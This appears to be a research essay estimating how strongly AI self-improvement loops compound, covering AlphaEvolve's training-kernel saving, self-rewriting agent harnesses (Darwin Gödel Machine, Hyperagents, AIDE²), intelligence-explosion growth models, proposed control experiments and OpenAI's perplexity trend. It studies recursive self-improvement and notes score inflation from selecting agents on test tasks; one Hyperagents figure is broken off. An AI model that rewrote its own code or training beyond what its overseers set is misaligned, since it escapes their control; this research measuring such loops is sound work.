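Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose length has increased about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects this to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further is no longer worthwhile. If training compute then grew only as fast as chip sales do now, at 2.5-fold a year, a 1% saving would equal four days of growth.

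The 15-fold rate includes gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At the 15-fold rate, the kernel was equivalent to less than a day and a half of ordinary progress.

The effect on the model is also small. A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, roughly the exponent that early studies of language models found, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. Adding 1% more compute lowers it by 0.05%, for instance from 2.000 to 1.999.

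Loss is hard to relate to what a model can do, so Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so 1% more compute adds 0.065 points. It would take about 15 savings like AlphaEvolve's to add one point, which is how much higher Claude Opus 4.8 scores than Opus 4.7. The best score has recently been rising by 14 points a year, so a gain of 0.065 points equals 1.7 days of progress at that rate.

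### The loop gain

A saving that improves the next base model may lead to another saving, and so on. These later savings are easiest to add up in units of log effective compute. A cut of *s* in training time is a saving of

*d* = −ln(1 − *s*)

so 1% is 0.01005 and 30% is 0.357.

Let *b* be the loop gain, the further saving per unit of saving already made. A saving of *d* leads to a further *bd* in the next generation, then *b*²*d* in the one after that. If *b* is below 1, the total is

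*d* + *bd* + *b*²*d* + … = *d*/(1 − *b*)

A loop gain of 0.5, for example, eventually doubles the original saving. If *b* is exactly 1, every later generation finds another *d*. If *b* is above 1, each generation finds more than the last.

To estimate *b* for AlphaEvolve, assume that Google puts the whole saving into more training. Assume also that the model behind the search had four times the effective compute of its predecessor, and that with the predecessor AlphaEvolve would have found nothing. The entire 1% is then the return on a fourfold step:

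*b* = 0.01005 / ln 4 ≈ 0.007

The original 1% saving therefore leads to a further saving of about 0.007% in the next generation. In a 90-day training run, the new kernel saves almost 22 hours. The resulting improvement in the base model saves nine minutes of the next run, and the improvement after that saves four seconds. Together, the later rounds raise the total saving from 1% to about 1.007%. If the step was fivefold instead of fourfold, *b* is 0.006.

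If a discovery system cuts training time by 30% in every generation, then with a fourfold step *b* is 0.357/1.386, or about 0.26, and the loop multiplies each saving by 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. With a fivefold step, *b* is 0.22 and the multiplier is 1.28. The loop now makes a noticeable difference, but it still fades. For *b* to reach 1 with a fourfold step, the system would have to cut training time by 75% in each generation, which would add as much effective compute as the step itself.

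A saving of 30% per generation would be large, requiring about 36 separate discoveries the size of AlphaEvolve's. Faster kernels alone would probably not be enough, since making every operation in the run 1.23 times as fast would save only 18.7%. The system would also have to find better training methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 30% saving equals about a third of a year's progress by the whole field.

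### What the formula hides

The estimate of 0.007 is an average over a fourfold increase in compute, but the loop depends on the marginal return, meaning what a slightly better model would add. The two can be very different. If AlphaEvolve could have saved 0.8% with the older model, the fourfold increase added only 0.2%, and *b* is about 0.0015. But if the older model fell just short of writing a useful heuristic, and 10% more compute was enough to get the full 1% saving, *b* was about 0.1 over that range. Comparisons of different models in the same harness show that both small and large returns are possible.

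The formula also treats *b* as constant, although the easy gains run out. Further speeding up the Gemini kernel can save at most another 4.3% of the original training time, so the loop gain from working on it must fall towards zero.

On the other hand, a discovery system can work on many targets at once, and the contributions from each add up. Ten kernels with the same return as this one would give a loop gain of about 0.07. If AlphaEvolve made everything in the run 1.23 times as fast, *b* would be about 0.15. The calculation also leaves out the engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saved. If the engineers used those months to find other speedups, the feedback was larger than calculated.

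Finally, the formula leaves out time. Each further power of *b* takes another generation, and Novikov and colleagues said that the feedback from AlphaEvolve takes months. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold step takes about ten months. At that pace, even a loop gain above 1 can produce only small savings for years. With *b* at 1.2 and a first saving of 1%, the saving reaches about 6% after ten more generations, which take more than eight years.

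### The same threshold in growth models

Economists have studied a similar condition in models of a software-driven intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software while the supply of chips stays fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a common version of the model:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

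Here *A* is software quality and *E* is research effort. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research, so that doubling software quality also doubles research effort. Progress then accelerates if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

This ratio, the returns to research effort, corresponds closely to *b*. Doubling software quality doubles the research effort, which leads to about *r* further doublings. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a precise version of this for a model in which every improvement takes the same time to deploy. If *r* is above 1, the logarithm of *A* eventually grows *r*-fold with each deployment delay, just as savings in the simple formula grow *b*-fold with each generation.

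Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several published estimates of *r* with a new one. Most come from the history of a particular field:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
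| AI efficiency, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Chan and colleagues explain that the historical figures may be too high because compute grew rapidly while researchers were improving the software, so some gains credited to software may have depended on more compute. The transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. But the true figure could be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training.

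An *r* of about 1 is consistent with a *b* of 0.007 because the growth models assume that AI does all AI research, whereas the AlphaEvolve figure covers one system's work on one kernel.

Tadepalli also argues that an explosion requires AI to pass two thresholds. It has to become more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research, and more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks. Without gains in capability, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and without gains in efficiency, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion. In a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too uncertain.

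Efficiency in this model means the efficiency of running AI, so AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel, which only makes training cheaper, doesn't directly count towards it. OpenAI's work with GPT-5.6 Sol fits the model better because it cut the cost of running OpenAI's models by 20%. That is a gain of 0.22 in log units, about 22 times the gain from the Gemini kernel. It would enlarge OpenAI's automated research workforce if the company's research agents run on the same improved system.

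### How strong the wider loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback from all the ways in which AI already helps with AI research. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- how much research effort increases with each ECI point
- how many ECI points a model gains per log unit of effective compute, about 6.5

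For the product to reach 1, each extra ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point. They based this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, and assumed that this gain had built up over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

The product is then a loop gain of about 0.6, which would multiply any saving by about 2.5. This would make the wider loop more than 80 times as strong as the one through AlphaEvolve's kernel. The difference is plausible because Anthropic's engineers use Claude for much of their work, not only for one part of a training run.

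The figure of 0.6 is probably too high as an average for the period, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and people's work is only one of the inputs to research. But the average may understate the current return, because the benefit of each extra point seems to be rising. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Neither team has the data to say exactly how close those systems are, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

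### How long each generation takes

Models without a delay can make an explosion look faster than it could be. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, using average estimates from three fields of AI (*λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01). The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before.

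This calculation also depends on *λ*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the research effort more than doubles the pace of progress. In growth models, *λ* is usually at most 1, on the assumption that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration takes almost two years.

The doublings also soon take less time than a training run. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. To address this, they suggest that developers could repeatedly improve an existing model through further training, or use more efficient methods to shorten the runs. They don't know how far either approach could go.

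Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that researchers have neglected the time each generation takes. In the standard equations, *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if *r* is above 1. Ord shows that this cannot happen if every generation takes at least some minimum time, because only a limited number of generations fit before any given date. Progress could still accelerate enormously.

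A faster kernel saves compute and also slightly shortens the loop. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could reduce the time per generation to almost nothing. Some loops are much quicker than others. A new way of making chips may take decades and a better pretraining method may take months, while an agent can rewrite its harness in seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the base model also got better. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long their generations take.

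### Whether experiments hold the loop back

A better AI researcher may have more good ideas than its developer has the chips to test. If so, adding AI researchers would eventually stop helping, and *r* would overstate the feedback.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this objection with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, and an explosion would be possible only if improving the software made new ideas easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

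Their two models gave opposite answers. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all research compute equally, but about zero when they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more compute.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run each year, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

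If experiments really take up that much compute, a faster kernel could save more compute than it does in the final training run alone. If OpenAI's experiments use the kernel as heavily as its final runs do, a 1% saving across all of this work would free ten times as much compute as the same saving in the final runs alone. OpenAI could use that compute to run more experiments. But if it also trained larger models, and the experiments had to grow in proportion, the number of experiments would stay the same.

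The objection applies less to kernels than to most AI research, because testing a kernel takes little compute compared with testing a new training method. A better base model could therefore help AlphaEvolve find faster kernels even if Google had few chips to spare for experiments. But Amdahl's law limits what faster kernels can save, and the training methods that might save much more need experiments that use a lot of compute.

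## Experiments that separate self-application from a better base model

The loop gain of 0.007 for AlphaEvolve's kernel depends on assumptions about how much a better Gemini helps the search. Google could instead measure this effect by training one extra model for comparison. No developer seems to have published such an experiment. The closest published experiments study systems that rewrite their own harness, which cost much less to study because they don't require training a new base model.

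### Three base models and one task

Self-application means using a system's own discoveries to improve that system or its base model. To measure its effect, researchers would run the same discovery task with three base models:

- an old model, which powered the search that found the saving
- a control model, which is new but whose training did not use the saving
- a looped model, which is like the control except that its training did use the saving

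The two new models must cost the same to train, so that the looped model gets slightly more training. If the developer stopped both after the same number of training steps, the looped model would be cheaper but no better, and the test would detect no self-application. All three models must also have the same harness, evaluator, starting program and number of proposals, and the solution to the task must be too recent to appear in their training data.

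Suppose the task is to speed up a kernel that nobody has optimised yet. These results are invented, and the saving has a far larger effect in them than a 1% cut in training time could plausibly have:

| Base model | Cut in the kernel's running time |
|---|---|
| Old | 10% |
| Control | 16% |
| Looped | 20% |

The looped model beats the old one by 10 percentage points. The control model gains 6 of these points without the saving, so they come from independent progress. The other 4 come from self-application. A developer that compared only its old and new systems would attribute all 10 to self-application.

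### When the order of subtraction matters

This comparison adds the saving last, on top of independent progress. With a fourth model, researchers could add it first, by training on the old data with the old methods but using the saving. Suppose the search with this model cuts the running time by 11%, which is again an invented number:

| | Without the saving | With the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Old data and methods | 10% | 11% |
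| New data and methods | 16% | 20% |

The saving now adds 1 point to the old model but 4 points to the new one. Both figures are correct, because the saving and the independent progress interact and add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. This could happen if the control model was almost able to write a certain kind of kernel and a little more training was enough for it to succeed.

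One way to split the credit is to average over the two orders. If *v* is the result of the search, the saving's share is

½[*v*(saving only) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(progress only)] = ½(11 − 10) + ½(20 − 16) = 2.5

Independent progress is credited with 7.5 points, the average of 6 and 9, and the two shares add up to the full 10. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Calculating it takes more tests as the number of ingredients grows. If the harness changed too, there would be eight combinations to test and six orders to average over.

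The average is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but a developer that wants to know what it would lose by giving up the saving now should use the 4 points, because it already has the new data and methods.

### Freezing the base model

A frozen-model control, which keeps the same model throughout, is a simpler way to rule out the effect of a better base model. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, a fixed model edits its own harness while the evaluator and test procedure also stay fixed. One edit made the agent produce and check a required answer file that it had previously left out.

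The best-known experiment of this kind, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. OpenAI's o1 read the log of a task the agent had failed and suggested one improvement, which the agent then made to its own code using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new version attempted a set of programming tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

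To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team also ran versions with one part changed. In one of them, the original agent wrote every change, so the improver never got better. The scores are the share of tasks that the best agent solved on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems in Python, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
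|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Improver never changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points and the version with the fixed improver gained 19. Self-application therefore accounts for the remaining 11 points, or 37% of the gain. On Polyglot it accounts for 10 of 24 points, or 42%. The archive mattered even more, since the system made almost no progress without it.

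These percentages are rough. The full system and the fixed improver ran for the same number of rounds, but a SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 for the full system and about $10,000 for the fixed improver. Zhang and colleagues repeated runs of the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They also picked the best agents using the same tasks they report scores on, which makes the scores too high. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks rather than 38.0%.

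Some of the gain may also come from using more computation per task. The improved agent makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose among them, which would help almost any agent. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes accounting for this by dividing a harness's gain into overfitting, extra computation during use and a remainder. The remainder is an upper limit on the harness improvement that carries over to other tasks. The paper also cites a finding that evolved harnesses do not reliably beat simpler methods, such as sampling more answers, on equal budgets.

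### Changing the model and the harness together

The Darwin Gödel Machine also provides real numbers for the problem of order. After the run, the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the original harness and the evolved one and tested them on SWE-bench:

| | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

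The newer model did no better than the older one in the original harness but scored 9.5 points higher in the evolved harness. The evolved harness added 30.0 points with the older model and 40.5 with the newer. Averaged over the two possible orders of changing the harness and the model, the harness accounts for 35.25 points of the total 39.5-point gain and the newer model for 4.25.

Anthropic trained the newer model without any help from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the model counts as independent progress. Self-application accounts for only part of the 35.25 points because, judging by the control, a fixed improver would have produced well over half of the harness's gain.

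How much a harness helps other models varies. The harness evolved on SWE-bench raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0%. The harness evolved on Polyglot, with o3-mini attempting the tasks, added only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot results hardly support this.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that decides what to improve stays the same. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets that step change too. Its system combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The paper compares this full system with a version whose meta agent never changes, using five runs of each. On predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the median accuracy was 0.710 for the full system and 0.0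 for the fixed version. On designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the scores were 0.372 and 0.213.

The first of these gaps is misleading because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and the full system partly learned how to present an answer. On both tasks, the full system's scores were not statistically significantly different from those of a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand.

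The more informative experiment moved the improved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, then kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best new task agent gained:

| | Original meta agent | Transferred meta agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original task agent | 0.0 | 0.620 |
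| Transferred task agent | 0.100 | 0.630 |

Here the order makes little difference. The transferred meta agent adds between 0.53 and 0.62, averaging 0.575, while the task agent adds an average of 0.055. The system had evidently become better at improving agents in general. The meta agent had built, among other things, a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. But the figure for the task agent alone is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 0.560.

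### Replacing the discoverer

Even if the looped model does better than the control, it may not matter that the system improved *itself*. The next Gemini would have benefited just as much if Claude, an ordinary autotuner or a team of engineers had found the same tiling heuristic. A replacement control tests whether self-application matters by giving the discovery task to another model, tool or team. Google unintentionally ran one when its ordinary design tools also found AlphaEvolve's edit to a TPU circuit.

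*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately ran this control for harnesses. It kept the model that solves the tasks fixed while seven different models wrote updates to its harness. It repeated this with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B as the solver, on three benchmarks. The average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark. On one benchmark, the small Qwen3.5-9B wrote the most useful updates, with a gain of 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

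In one task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 because it left out a filtering step. Instructions from either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus 4.6 itself raised the score to 1.0, so the improvement did not depend on Opus writing its own instructions. The two sets of instructions listed essentially the same steps.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the choice of writer matters little, but the gains were small enough that a difference of a few points is proportionally large. A gain of 3.8 points is more than two and a half times the 1.5 points from Qwen3-235B's updates on the same benchmark. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that no writer led consistently. Qwen3-235B's updates brought the largest gain on SWE-bench, 8.2 points, and the smallest on a test of tool use, 0.6 points.

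The solver mattered much more. On SWE-bench, the largest gain from updates was 19.3 points for Qwen3-235B, but only 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the stronger Opus 4.6. Qwen3-32B often failed to open the new instructions, while Opus had less room to improve. So the value of a harness discovery depends heavily on the base model that uses it and can shrink as that model gets better.

Weco AI, which builds AI research agents, compared a self-improved research agent with one that people had built. Its system, AIDE², has an inner agent that works on AI research tasks and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven were successive improvements, which together raised the inner agent's score on hidden tests from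 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The improvements held up on four outside benchmarks, where the final agent equalled or beat the production agent. The outer agent in this run was the production agent itself, which stayed unchanged for all eight days. The run therefore shows that a human-built agent can improve another agent, which is not yet self-application.

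Weco tested self-application in what it calls the ignition test. It used the inner agent from step 47 as the outer agent in three new runs and the production agent in three others. All six runs started from the same inner agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent, a difference within the 0.007 that Srikanth and colleagues treat as noise in the main run. The self-improved agent reached its final level in about 20 steps and the production agent in about 40, but they consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

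Matching the production agent is still an achievement, because the self-improved agent emerged within days, while people had spent two years on the production one. Self-application may sometimes lead to earlier improvements rather than larger ones.

### Crediting the system with time gained

People would probably have found many of the savings eventually. If so, the system deserves credit only for how much sooner it found them. The AlphaEvolve white paper compares days of automated search with several months of engineering, which suggests that Google's engineers could have improved the tiling heuristic themselves.

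Suppose the engineers would have found an equally good heuristic six months later, and Google starts a large training run every ten months. If the timing is random, the chance that a run starts within those six months is 60%. On average, the system's contribution is then 60% of a 1% saving in one training run, plus whatever the engineers did with the time it freed up. If no run starts in that window, the next base model is no better than it would have been without the system.

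If engineers would never have improved this kernel themselves, the discovery system deserves credit for the speedup for longer, though not forever, because a new chip may need a new heuristic. A developer could estimate how long engineers would have taken by withholding a random sample of kernels from the discovery system and recording when people improve them. The developer would forgo some savings, but this is much more reliable than asking engineers afterwards.

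*Hyperagents* includes a similar comparison between an early start and a late one. When the meta agent could keep changing for 200 rounds on the mathematics task, agents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and agents starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. The transferred agents had a large advantage in the shorter experiment with fixed meta agents, but when agents starting from scratch could improve themselves, they had almost caught up by the end. Zhang and colleagues suggest that improvements may compound across runs, but their data are also consistent with a head start that fades.

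### Retraining, and what CompoundingKernel compounds

SIA also retrains its task model, which brings it closer to the loop through training. It edits the harness first and turns to the weights once progress stalls. Hebbar and colleagues report the best score at each stage:

| Task | Start | Harness only | Harness and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
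| Speed of a GPU kernel | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from genetic data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Most of the gain in the first and third tasks came from the harness, but 99% of the gain in the kernel task came from retraining the weights, which cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds.

SIA always adds retraining last, and the team did not test retraining with the original harness, so its effect can't be averaged over the two orders. Retraining alone might have done as well, or it might work only once the harness can compile kernels and report errors. Some of the last 20 points in the classification result may also be overfitting, because the training reward came from running the model's programs on the same test cases that determined the final score.

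Without retraining, K-Search produced a kernel with almost the same running time on what appears to be the same problem, though it used stronger base models.

Amazon's CompoundingKernel shows how much a system can build on its own results without retraining. Qu, Wang and colleagues call the system self-improving in *CompoundingKernel* (2026). In November 2026, its kernels ranked first on the three public SOL-ExecBench leaderboards it entered. Across 209 problems, the kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline.

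Gains compound through the collection of kernels. Each problem has its own archive, which stores every correct kernel along with its timings and the kernel it came from. A controller reads the archive, chooses a kernel to build on and writes a direction for the next agent to try. On one problem, the best line of descent went from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline's speed in 270 steps, 76 of which brought no improvement or made the kernel slower. The agents have no memory beyond the archive, and agents in one run cannot read another run's archives.

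The harness improves too, but only when the team stops and restarts the agents. Helper agents propose fixes, and people approve them. One fix multiplied the number of kernels evaluated per hour by 3.6. Claude Opus 5.5 powers both the controller and the agents throughout, so the weights never change, and nothing in the system lowers the cost of training the next Claude.

Qu and colleagues also replaced the language model in the controller with an ordinary program that chose kernels by formula. Given equal time, the version with the language model did better on 35 of 38 problems because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Per attempt, the two versions chose about equally well. Compounding also slowed quickly, with the first 2% of candidates producing 81% of the total gain, as measured by the benchmark's score.

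### Why harness experiments do not measure the pretraining loop

These experiments support a limited form of self-application. A system can rewrite its harness and then find further improvements that the original version would have missed, at least on programming tasks and a few others. The experiments do not quantify the effect of the feedback loop through Gemini's training.

A better harness helps in the next round, whereas a faster kernel helps only indirectly, through the training of the next base model, and much of the benefit may be lost in that step. Even if self-application produces 37% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, it could still account for almost none of the gain from one Gemini generation to the next.

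A harness can only draw on abilities the base model already has, whereas more pretraining can give the model new ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the code that trains its own base model, but they left this out because it was too expensive and complex.

Srikanth and colleagues had AIDE²'s agents write kernels, then used the kernels to train small language and image models. They counted a kernel as a false success if it looked faster in isolation but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup. The rate of false successes fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. A better harness may therefore produce more real training speedups from the same search. However, the test covered only 38 combinations of kernel and model, and AIDE² never ran on any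 of the trained models.

### What the full test would cost

Google already has the old model and presumably a looped one, so the main expense would be training the control. If a training run costs $100 million, to pick a figure for illustration, a control trained from scratch would cost another $100 million.

A cheaper control is possible for AlphaEvolve's kernel. The new tiling leaves the results of the computation unchanged apart from rounding, so the control is a model with about 1% less training. Google could take weights saved late in the looped model's run and finish training from there on a slightly shorter schedule. If this final stage is a tenth of the run, the control costs about $10 million, plus post-training.

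The bigger problem is noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

*n* = 16(*σ*/*δ*)²

searches per model, where *δ* is the difference they hope to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation between repeated searches. The calculated effect of AlphaEvolve's kernel on the next generation is a further saving of only 0.007 percentage points. If repeated searches vary by 0.1 points, which is an assumption, each model needs almost 3,300 searches. At $22,000 each, the price of a Darwin Gödel Machine run, the searches for the control and the looped model would cost about $144 million, more than training the control from scratch.

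Two training runs with the same budget can produce slightly different models. Extra searches would not remove these random differences, so researchers would need several controls and several looped models.

The test is much easier if the saving is large. A system that saved 30% in every generation might find almost 9 points more with the looped model than with the control. Even if results varied by 3 points between searches, a few searches per model would be enough to detect that difference.

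Researchers could also exaggerate a small saving. Doubling the training compute raises effective compute as much as about 69 successive savings of 1%, so they could train one model with twice the compute of another, compare how well the two search, and divide the difference by 69. This would estimate the effect of a single saving without thousands of searches, if search ability rises smoothly with compute. If it jumps at some threshold, the average could be far from the effect of the next 1% saving.

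Smaller models would make it affordable to repeat the training. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. On H100 GPUs running at 40% of their peak speed, this is about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1.25 million at $2.50 an hour. Averaging over both orders requires four models, and training each of them three times would cost about $15 million. The results of ThetaEvolve and Qwen3.5-9B show that models of about this size can do useful work in a discovery system.

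But the result might not apply to Gemini. The gains that Lin and colleagues measured on SWE-bench rose from 4.4 to 19.3 points and then fell to 2.6 as the solver got stronger, so a test at one size could greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect at another. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes and see whether the effect followed a trend before extrapolating to a frontier model.

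## Attributing progress in models already in use

Only the developer of a frontier model can afford to train the control that a three-model comparison needs, so outsiders have to work from what developers publish. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures on how well its base models predict text, and the head of Google DeepMind said that self-improvement had driven the latest Gemini models. OpenAI's figures are precise but don't show what caused the improvement, and the head of Google DeepMind didn't say how much self-improvement had contributed.

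### OpenAI's loss record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The natural logarithm of perplexity, here 2.08, is the loss that pretraining is meant to reduce.

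In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and colleagues plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. If compute had grown steadily, scaling laws would predict a gradual slowdown, because each doubling of compute lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before.

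The factor of seven is uncertain. METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and reviewed by an editor. Only a handful of the models came out after the breakpoint, and a straight line through them cannot show whether progress is still speeding up.

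The way OpenAI measured the loss may also exaggerate the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned that the figures may not correct for a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 1.00 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has a loss of 1.11 per token. OpenAI changed tokenizers during the slow period, so correcting for this would make the early decline steeper and the acceleration smaller. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

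### Why a faster trend does not identify a loop

A feedback loop speeds up progress, but so does a larger push from outside the loop, and both can produce the same curve. Suppose each generation gains *I* from independent progress, plus *b* times the previous generation's gain, where *b* is the loop gain. If *b* is below 1, the gain per generation settles at

*I*/(1 − *b*)

If this gain doubles, *I* may have doubled without any loop, or *b* may have risen from 0 to 0.5 while *I* stayed the same. A 7.1-fold increase could come from 7.1 times as much independent progress, a rise in *b* from 0 to 0.86, or many combinations of the two. A loop gain above 1 would make the gains keep growing from one generation to the next, but nine months is too short to see this. Even over a longer period, rapidly growing investment could produce the same pattern.

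OpenAI's progress has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve a loop. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could quickly train larger models because it had built up more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

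A rough calculation shows that gw's explanation could account for the whole acceleration. It assumes that, over a small range, the loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. At the frontier, effective compute, which includes the gains from better algorithms, grows about 15-fold a year. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing only 1.46-fold a year and then returned to the 15-fold rate, the loss would fall 7.1 times as fast as before. For METR's range of a four- to tenfold acceleration, the earlier growth would have been between 2.0-fold and 1.3-fold a year. So the acceleration could be large mainly because OpenAI's pretraining had been improving so slowly before.

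Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also fits this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had not levelled off beforehand. The companies used different test data, so the loss values themselves are not comparable.

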